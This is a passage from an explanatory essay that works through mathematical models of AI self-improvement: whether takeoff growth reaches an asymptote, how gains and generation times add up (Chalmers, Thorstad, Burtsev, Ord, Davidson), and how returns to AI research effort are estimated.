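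The time needed for the 366-fold gain changes only gradually as p passes the tipping value of 1. It is 39.5 months if p is 0.99, 38.3 months if p is 1 and 37.2 months if p is 1.01. Only the last case has an asymptote, and it is 54 years away. Moravec (2003) gives a formula for the asymptote's timing in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If p is written as (n + 1)/n, the asymptote comes n units of time after the start. A unit is 6.5 months in the worked example, so the asymptote comes after 6.5 months if p is 2, 65 months if p is 1.1 and 649 months if p is 1.01.

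The time AI takes to reach a given level therefore depends heavily on whether r is 0.7 or 1.4, but very little on whether it is just above or just below 1. The gap between the cases in the table also grows with the distance to that level, from barely a month after one doubling to more than seven years after a 366-fold increase.

### What infinity means in the model

Many people first object to an equation with an asymptote because nothing real becomes infinite. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this objection in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A literal singularity would need a doubling time that falls to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect one. Felten added that almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

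In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the last point. He pointed out that world population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and that almost every measure of human output shows the same long-run pattern. He agreed that growth rates can't keep rising forever, but said the important question was whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

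Population also shows how such a model can fail. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population figures with a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, which they calculated as Friday, 13 November 2026. Writing a month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world population was still finite. The curve described a very long period of accelerating growth but could not predict how that period would end.

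Chan and colleagues write that their equation breaks down in the limit, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Li and colleagues call the asymptote a property of the idealised power law, because it disappears if the research rate levels off.

I find this reply convincing, but it leaves open how early the equation fails, and in the worked example that could be quite early. At 15.0 months A is doubling every two weeks. Five days before the asymptote it is doubling every 33 hours and has grown about 134,000-fold. A frontier training run can currently take three months or more, so unless developers shorten such runs or do without them, the last part of the curve could not happen. The example also begins with growth of more than 500 percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested equations of this kind against growth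 of a few percent a year.

Felten's objection rules out a literal infinity, but not a period of faster-than-exponential growth. A process can follow the A^1.39 curve for a year, multiply A by a hundred and then level off, without A ever becoming infinite. In the next post on the CITP blog, however, Felten set aside all faster-than-exponential growth and took exponential growth as the obvious alternative.

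Felten makes a better argument in the same post. Chess programs' ratings have risen linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. If designing AI systems is similar, he reasoned, the speed of progress might be proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, and growth would be barely faster than linear. One weakness of the comparison is that a chess rating is itself a logarithm of playing strength. The assumption is still coherent, and the table of growth laws includes it. If progress starts with 1,000 AI researchers and the usual 4.5-month doubling time, the 366-fold gain would take more than a century under this assumption. In Jones's equation, with β at 1.01, this corresponds to an r of only about 0.1.

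## Adding up the gains from each generation

Even if Good's chain of ever better machines never ends, the machines may never reach some levels of ability, because endless improvements can add up to a small total.

Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more capable than the people who designed it, the second is 5 percent more capable than the first, the third is 2.5 percent more capable than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is more capable than its designer, but the third is only 18 percent ahead of the people, the tenth is 21 percent ahead, and no machine ever gets 22 percent ahead.

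Percentage gains compound to a finite total if the percentages have a finite sum. Otherwise, the total grows without limit. If each gain is nine tenths of the one before (10 percent, 9 percent, 8.1 percent and so on), the percentages add up to 100 and the compounded gain approaches 165 percent. If the gains are instead 10 percent, 10/2 percent, 10/3 percent and so on, the compounded gain has no ceiling. Ord makes the same point about gains that shrink as 1/n, though whether the total grows without limit in a finite time also depends on how long each generation takes. Growth in this second series is very slow, taking about 620 generations to double the starting level and more than 10,000 to overtake the first series.

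### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit premises, using "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse:

1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
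3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, shortage or decision to stop gets in the way. To support the first, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people could in principle simulate a brain. The step to AI+ depends on people building AI by a method they can improve, unlike biological reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence but doesn't produce geniuses when people get better at it. Programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement.

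The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's chain. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ (delta) is the gap in intelligence between them. Each later machine in the sequence must be at least δ more intelligent than the machine that built it. Chalmers assumes that a machine with a lead of δ over its creator can build a machine at least δ more intelligent than any its creator could build. AI₀ could build AI₁, so AI₁ can build a machine at least δ above itself, which is AI₂. The same reasoning gives AI₃ and every later machine.

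Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. If people score 100 and AI₁ scores 110, AI₂ scores at least 121 and AI₃ at least 133. Scores pass 10,000, the level of AI++, by the 49th machine.

The fixed minimum step excludes a convergent sequence. In the halving chain, the second machine gains only 5 percent on the first, so it doesn't qualify as AI₂ and the sequence ends at AI₁. The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, objected that increases that shrink exponentially reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the definition of δ already rules out such increases. That is logically correct, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone can build the machines it describes. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that design ability keeps pace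 with intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers it the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published responses concentrated on it.

A teacher in one of David Chalmers's audiences proposed a "teaching explosion", using an argument of the same form as I. J. Good's for an intelligence explosion. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. Few people would expect this to happen, so the example shows how much such arguments depend on the gains not shrinking from one generation to the next. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 percent better produces pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and suspects that the limits of the brain would reduce the gains.

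### The multiplication factor

The proportionality thesis is easier to assess with a number attached. Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes possible a further improvement of size k, which makes possible another of size k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This comes to 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. From k = 1 upwards, the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky takes k from nuclear reactors such as Fermi's pile. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod a little further out, then settled at a new, higher value. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, and the chain reaction multiplies them by 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99.

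In Chalmers's chain, k measures how well design ability keeps up with intelligence. A machine that is 1 percent more intelligent than its creator can design a successor that is about k percent more intelligent than itself. The proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that k is at least 1. If k is 0.5, a first gain of 10 percent leads to gains of 4.9 and then 2.4 percent, almost the same as in the halving chain.

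| k | 1 ÷ (1 − k) | Final level after a first gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.21 times the start |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.6 times |
| 0.98 | 50 | 117 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 13,800 times |
| 1 or more | no finite value | passes every level |

The proportionality thesis is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion requires. A k of 0.98 is enough for a hundredfold gain, although it takes 168 generations instead of 49. Chalmers makes a related concession, that the thesis only has to hold until AI reaches superintelligence.

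Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI by the k they imply. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1, because most problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. If an AI's gain is the logarithm of the work it invests, then 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 6.908, and reinvesting that gain raises it only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", k is just above 1, as in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its output. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1. One argument for this case is that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large step in intelligence. Another is that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, whereas an AI could make similar improvements to itself.

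When k is below 1, the effects of each improvement die away, but progress as a whole can continue. If human researchers add 10 units of capability every year and k is 0.5, the feedback raises this to 20 units a year, and capability still grows without limit. In Jones's research equation, r plays the same part as k. With an r of 0.7, a one-off increase of 1 percent in computing power eventually leaves A about 2.3 percent higher than it would otherwise be, while A keeps rising because the researchers keep working. The halving chain, by contrast, levels off because each machine's ability limits what it can design, however long it works.

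### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers has not shown that gains won't shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers expected a 10 percent rise in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 percent. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design ability was greater than an average person's by a fairly small amount, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

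The objection succeeds against the Turing example. At most, the example shows that k was high at one moment, but Chalmers needs it to stay near 1 for dozens of generations. Further evidence is needed to tell whether the gains shrink, and whether they shrink fast enough for their sum to converge.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same depletion, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. This decline is good evidence that progress will need more and more effort, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. In Jones's equation, a larger β slows the growth of A but never stops it. Ord points out that this result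 comes from the equation's simple form, and that a more flexible equation can easily level off. Data on drug approvals or chip densities would support convergence only if they showed the required effort approaching infinity at some finite level of A.

Thorstad also argues, as Felten did from chess ratings, that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power likewise brought only linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. This evidence, too, is about how fast intelligence grows, because linear growth eventually passes any level. Some of it also depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a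 measure that improves exponentially. METR has since published one, the time horizon, though it has problems of scale too.

A bottleneck can impose a ceiling or only slow progress. Thorstad notes that if programmers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. But if the bottleneck is in the research process, it limits how fast A rises, and research at ten times the old pace still eventually passes any level. Researchers can also replace the algorithm. Yudkowsky observes that a pile of uranium won't push the control rod back out, whereas an intelligent system would look for a way around an obstacle.

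Physical limits do imply convergence. Thorstad's example is the transistor, which is now only about ten times as wide as an atom and cannot keep shrinking. The remaining question is how much improvement is possible before reaching such limits.

Slower growth is enough for Thorstad's argument, because the hypothesis he attacks is that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author answer this kind of criticism by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and is much less exposed to the objections. They also defend strong growth as plausible, using evidence from machine learning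 and a model of the conditions it requires. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes more cautiously that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

If the first AI-designed system is 50 percent better than its predecessor and k is 0.9, the gains shrink from the start, and the total improvement levels off at about 58-fold. Someone could accept everything Thorstad argues about diminishing returns and still expect an improvement of that size.

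### Recursive criticality

A single fixed k is a simplification, since both the feedback and the difficulty of research change as AI improves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets them vary and defines a "recursive reproduction number":

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much a small rise in AI capability could increase research productivity, and χ (chi) is the share of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment. The divisor σ (sigma) is how much the same rise lowers productivity by using up the easier ideas. Suppose a small rise in capability could make research 6 percent more productive, half of that gain survives, and using up easier ideas lowers productivity by 2 percent. The reproduction number is then 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5.

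A small lead in capability grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress but also uses up the easier ideas faster, so in the basic model it doesn't change the number. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether AI development has passed the threshold.

Passing the threshold also doesn't imply endless growth. Burtsev places a frontier at a finite level of capability and lets σ rise without limit as AI approaches it, so the reproduction number always falls back below 1. The simulations differ only in the strength of the feedback, a. Burtsev labels the halfway point to the frontier artificial general intelligence and the 80 percent point superintelligence. The table shows how long AI takes to reach the first point, and then how long it takes to get from there to the second.

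| Feedback, a | Peak reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years from halfway to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different regimes, so the years are not forecasts. The comparison between rows is more informative. When a is 3, the reproduction number is above 1 only while AI climbs from about 11 to 30 percent of the way to the frontier, and it never exceeds 1.06. This growth does not look explosive, but AI reaches the halfway mark in about half the time. When a is 0.5, AI never comes near the threshold, but the feedback still brings the 80 percent mark forward by 22 years.

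In Burtsev's model, several laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none does so alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, which copies some of its methods. Each laboratory's gains would die away in isolation, but with copying, every improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two laboratories.

### Ceilings

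Burtsev's frontier belongs to one research paradigm, and a new idea can move it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) uses games to explore a separate question, whether intelligence has a final upper limit. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn and nothing can improve on it, so a world consisting only of that game could have no intelligence explosion, however fast its computers ran. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computation, so chess programs can get closer to perfect play without reaching it.

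For the real world, Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A formal version gives every system a score between 0 and 1, averaged over all possible environments with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical system called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it, so real systems can only approach that score. Because intelligence is bounded on this scale, the gains of successive machines have to add up to a finite total.

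Hutter leaves open the possibility of an explosion. People may be so far below the limit that the climb would look like an explosion to them. Close to the limit, a tiny advantage might still decide which system prevails, much as a split second can decide a race. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best possible score, but he can't rule it out. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation can do.

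AI could also stop improving long before it reached the limits of intelligence. Ord lists six places where it might level off:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict every chaotic system.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
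- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack important knowledge, especially the kind that people can't easily put into words.
- The system that starts the process may have flaws that stall it early.

Better chips, algorithms and data could raise several of these ceilings, so AI progress might level off and then take off again after a breakthrough.

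A modeller can add a ceiling to an explosive equation by subtracting a term that starts out tiny and grows faster than the rest. In the singular example from the first section, A starts at 1, rises at a speed of A² ÷ 10 a month and reaches infinity at month 10. If the modeller subtracts A³ ÷ 10,000 from the speed, the new term reduces it by a thousandth at the start and by a hundredth when A is 10. At 1,000 the two terms are equal, so growth would stop. The curve becomes a steep S that passes 100 at 9.95 months, 500 at 10.05 and 990 at 10.10, then approaches 1,000 without reaching it.

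With this ceiling, AI reaches a threshold of 100 about a day and a half later than it otherwise would, and it never reaches a threshold of 2,000. With a ceiling of 50, AI would never reach 100, although an observer who saw it pass 10 after nine and a half months might well expect it to. A ceiling prevents AI from crossing a threshold only if it is below that threshold, and early data provide little information about how high the ceiling is.

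Two of Ord's six ceilings, the limits of intelligence and of physical resources, can't rule out a system that does AI research as well as people, because people already do it. Poor training data, the limits of neural networks or a flawed starting system could still prevent one. Any of the six ceilings might be too low for AI to reach a threshold as distant as AI++. Chalmers argues that even then, a limit on intelligence need not limit what AI systems achieve by working faster and in greater numbers. A system no more intelligent than the scientists of the Manhattan Project, but able to do their five years of work in a second, would be many levels beyond us.

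## Adding up the time each generation takes

Chalmers's argument describes how a chain of better and better machines could pass any level, but it leaves out how long each machine takes to build. Ord argues that takeoff models have neglected this generation time, which runs from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. He borrowed the term from fields such as population biology, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born.

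### Rounds that keep getting shorter

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen once AI systems did the research that makes computers cheaper. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Once the artificial computer scientists matched the total capacity of the human ones, the research community would be twice as large, and the halving time would drop to two years. As computers got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still.

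In Ord's simpler version, AI does all the research on computers, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the following one takes three, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point computer speed would have doubled infinitely many times.

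Solomonoff's own equations have no separate rounds, and the date of the asymptote depends on spending. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting prices, enough machines to match the whole human computer science community, the asymptote is 4.6 years away. With a hundredth of that budget, it is 21.5 years away. Solomonoff expected the process to start around 2025 and to reach the asymptote about 11 years later if people spent $10 million a year on the machines. He took the predicted infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that date, but thought the artificial research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

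The times can have a finite sum even if computers don't double in speed every round. In 1999 Moravec tried weaker and weaker links between knowledge and computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, computers that do their own research improve exponentially. If it rises with the square of knowledge, their power becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec had expected no such infinity anywhere in this range, and he found the equations between the two cases hard to solve. By 2003 he had found the border shown in the earlier table of growth laws, between A × log A and A × (log A)². The same split appears with the logarithm of the logarithm, and the pattern seems to continue indefinitely.

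Ord restates Moravec's border in terms of generations. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the nth machine works n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total has no limit. If it works n² times as fast, all the rounds fit into 1.65 years. Some cases between these are so similar that no laboratory will ever complete enough rounds to tell from the elapsed time whether the total is finite. Rounds of 1/(n × ln n) years, counted from n = 2, have an infinite total, but it passes five years only after about 10^29 rounds. If the rounds take 1/(n × (ln n)²) years, the total never exceeds 2.2 years.

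### Ord's theorem

In all these examples, A grows without limit if the rounds continue forever, so only the times matter. Ord's theorem also covers rounds whose gains shrink:

Growth is singular exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one.

Together, the two conditions are enough for singular growth, which means that A passes every finite level before some fixed date. For any level, some round takes A past it, because the gains have an infinite sum. The times have a finite sum, so every round ends before the same fixed date.

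Growth can be singular only if both conditions hold. If the times have an infinite sum, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

The table gives an example of each combination, with A starting at 100.

| | Gains with an infinite sum | Gains with a finite sum |
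|---|---|---|
| **Times with a finite sum** | Rounds take 12, 6, 3 ... months and each adds 10. A passes every level before month 24. | Rounds take 12, 6, 3 ... months and add 10, 5, 2.5 ... Infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months, but A never passes 120. |
| **Times with an infinite sum** | Every round takes 12 months and doubles A. A eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. | Every round takes 12 months, and the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 ... A creeps towards 120 forever. |

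Only the top left case has an asymptote, although its gains are modest. An asymptote requires both gains that don't shrink too quickly and rounds that become short enough, and greatly exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years. This process still has no asymptote, because the times add up to infinity. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have an asymptote, because the gains add up to infinity in a finite total time.

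But that asymptote is about 100 years away, and after 50 years A has reached only about 70. Someone concerned about AI reaching a particular level would have far more reason to worry about the process without an asymptote.

### A minimum generation time

Suppose every round takes at least three months. Then at most four rounds fit into a year and 40 into a decade, so A is finite on every date, however much each round adds. The argument also works if the generation time varies, as long as it stays above some positive minimum.

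The next table shows how many months each gain takes in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model if no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3.

| Gain in A | Every doubling takes 24 months | Doubling times keep halving | Doubling times halve until they reach 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 24 | 24 | 24 |
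| 16-fold | 96 | 45 | 45 |
| 32-fold | 120 | 46.5 | 48 |
| 1,024-fold | 240 | 47.95 | 63 |
| 1,048,576-fold | 480 | just under 48 | 93 |
| infinite | never | 48 | never |

In the last column, A reaches 32 times its starting value at month 48, when A becomes infinite in the model without a minimum. The minimum delays the thousandfold gain by 15 months, but A still makes that gain in about a quarter of the time it would need without any speed-up. The minimum therefore removes the asymptote but leaves most of the acceleration before it.

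A modeller can also represent the wait as a delay in a continuous equation, as Li and colleagues do with Jones's research equation. In their version, the research workforce depends on the AI that existed a fixed time earlier, because an improvement adds to the workforce only after developers deploy it. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the current level of A.

Their proof takes one delay at a time. If the delay is three months, the workforce over the next three months depends only on AI that already exists. That workforce is finite, so it makes a finite amount of progress. That progress determines the workforce for the following three months, which is therefore finite too, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. The equation therefore has no asymptote for any value of r. Li and colleagues show that their version with randomly timed discoveries has none either.

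With r above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. For a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, Li and colleagues calculate that the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that pace, A goes from a thousand to a million in 6.4 months and to a trillion in the next 6.4. The delay matters more at the beginning. In the earlier example with the same r, A rose 366-fold in 15 months. With a three-month delay, the same rise takes about 30 months.

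This result assumes that every improvement takes effect only after a delay. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately. Ord adds that an asymptote is still possible if the delay shrinks to zero quickly enough. Whether the result applies to real research therefore depends on whether the improvements that matter have a minimum delay.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

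The doubling time depends on both how long a round takes and how much A grows in that round. In Ord's example, a round that takes one second and doubles A gives the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. The doubling time can therefore shrink towards zero even if every round takes as long as the first.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per month. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one month. If the gains arrive only at the end of each month, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. The average doubling times in those months are 30, 19, 11, 6 and 3 days. They fall because the number of doublings in each round rises from one to about 11, while every round still takes a month. An observer who saw only that the doubling time roughly halved each month might mistakenly expect an asymptote within days.

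The earlier example of growth at 10, 20 and then 30 percent a month can mislead in the same way. Treating the percentages as continuously compounded rates, Ord calculates that it follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The first doubling takes 3.7 months and the hundredth takes less than six days. But the nth doubling time shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which is even slower than 1/n, so the total time has no limit. The first 100 doublings take 37 months, and the first 10,000 take 372 months.

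### From seconds to decades

In AI research, rounds vary in length. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the instructions and programs that surround the underlying model, in seconds. Designing and using a better training method takes months. Building a chip factory takes years, and Ord expects that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, would take decades.

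The shortest rounds probably fail the theorem's other condition, because their gains run out. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold may improve for a while, but Ord thinks it very unlikely to keep improving without changes to the model itself. Better models and chips offer larger gains, but training the models and manufacturing the chips takes time, whether people or machines do it. Ord expects AI to shorten each kind of round substantially until it reaches some minimum length, and considers it highly unlikely that any kind could get arbitrarily close to zero.

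This is an engineering judgement that the theorem doesn't prove. It is plausible, though, because an asymptote would require useful improvements in every round, even as rounds shrink to a day, then a minute, then a millisecond.

The length of the rounds also determines whether a smooth equation is good enough. When a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the feedback well. Three-month rounds are too long for a smooth curve if A is supposed to double every two weeks, as it does by month 15 of the worked example. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

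### Retraining from scratch

Modellers have studied training time more closely than any other delay. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the objection that new ideas can't speed up research until developers have trained a new model that uses them. At the time, a leading model took about three months to train, and major releases came one to two years apart.

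Davidson starts with a loop that has no training step and estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The number could be as low as 2 or above 10. In the worked example with an r of 1.39, it is about 2.6.

With a training step added, the whole loop runs twice as fast only when both steps take half as long. Developers can halve training time by using a doubling in software efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining slows the most explosive scenarios most, because a loop that needed only one doubling without training now needs two.

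This answer allows training runs to become arbitrarily short. A three-month run that halves after every six doublings lasts about two hours after 60 doublings. The successive training times have a finite sum, so training doesn't remove the asymptote. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't divide such short runs among enough chips in parallel. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. The two agree that progress can accelerate while runs are getting shorter, and disagree only about what happens at the end.

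Forethought also ran a spreadsheet model that begins when AI has just automated AI research and software progress is about ten times as fast as in 2025. The model assigns half the computing power to finding better algorithms and half to continual retraining. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software progress becomes infinite.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
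|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20 percent longer in the simpler analysis. The spreadsheet starts with longer training runs because it assumes that automation arrives before developers have shortened them. In the simpler analysis, developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. Retraining would therefore delay a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one.

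Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if the first automated researchers still take about three months to train. An explosion that fast is much more plausible if training runs have already shortened to a month or less. Developers can also improve AI systems without training new models, through better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running them. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, might help too. If these methods bring large gains, progress could be very fast between training runs.

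Developers could also avoid the wait by retraining continually, and the spreadsheet already assumes that they do. The AI keeps the benefit of its earlier training, so the model leaves out the time needed to start from scratch with each generation. The spreadsheet is therefore a weak answer to the objection in its original form. The simpler analysis does include a separate training step, but the reliability of its result depends on how far developers can shorten that step. Neither model sets a minimum time per generation, so their infinite endpoints are less informative than the slowdown before those endpoints.

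### From human speed to machine speed

Ord considers the following sequence quite plausible. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The earlier example with a three-month minimum follows this pattern. A first doubles in 24 months, then speeds up until month 42, after which it doubles every three months until a ceiling slows it. With a ceiling at 10,000 times the starting level, growth begins to slow noticeably around month 70. With a ceiling at 5 times the starting level, A would level off before the rounds shortened to three months, so the fast exponential phase would never happen.

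The second exponential phase also depends on each round multiplying A by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. If the factor increased as the AI workforce grew, growth would remain faster than exponential, as it does in Li and colleagues' delayed equation when r is above 1. A minimum generation time rules out an asymptote in all three cases.

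A takeoff can still be fast. Under Ord's permanent tenfold speed-up, doublings that used to take 24 months would take 2.4, so A would be about a thousand times its starting level after two years and a million times after four. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, A goes to infinity after four years, but it stays below its level under Ord's speed-up until about two minutes before then.

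## Estimating the returns to research effort

The returns to research effort, r, affect how much AI progress speeds up before rounds of research reach their minimum length. Nobody can yet observe r for AI systems doing research, so modellers estimate it from what human researchers have achieved. Most central estimates for AI software are somewhat above 1, but they are uncertain enough that r could be above or below the tipping value.

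### Counting doublings

To estimate r, modellers compare doublings of software efficiency with doublings of the total research work done so far. This total is a better measure than current headcount because a field with a steady 100 researchers has done twice as much work after twenty years as after ten, even though its headcount hasn't grown. If effort grows exponentially, the choice of measure hardly matters, because the total doubles about as often as yearly effort does.

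In that case, we can estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubles by the number of times research effort doubles over the same period. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and effort every 12.6 months, then over ten years efficiency doubles 13.3 times and effort 9.5 times, so r is 1.4.

The method comes from growth economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. They calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. For computer chips, research productivity falls 7 percent a year and chip density grows 35 percent a year,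 so β is 0.2.

For most crops β is much higher. One calculation for corn gave 7.2. Two for cotton gave 2.5 and −0.9, and the negative value would mean that ideas for improving cotton were getting easier to find. Because β varies so much between fields, a modeller can't simply use a value from elsewhere in the economy for AI.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared several ways of estimating r. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. They got 0.25 when they fitted the yearly data with a version of Jones's research equation that includes random shocks.

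For most kinds of AI software, researchers have only an average growth rate and no yearly series, which is too little data for an ordinary statistical fit. Erdil and colleagues recommend Bayesian inference instead. The modeller starts with a wide range of possible values for λ, β and the size of the random shocks, then gives more weight to the combinations that would have made the observed progress likely. This produces a central value and a range for r.

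### Estimates for AI software

The best-documented case in Forethought's report is Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every 9 months. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

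Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form. Forethought considers all four less relevant to leading AI systems than image recognition. It also made a much rougher estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median algorithm improving by 28 percent a year on large problems while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent.

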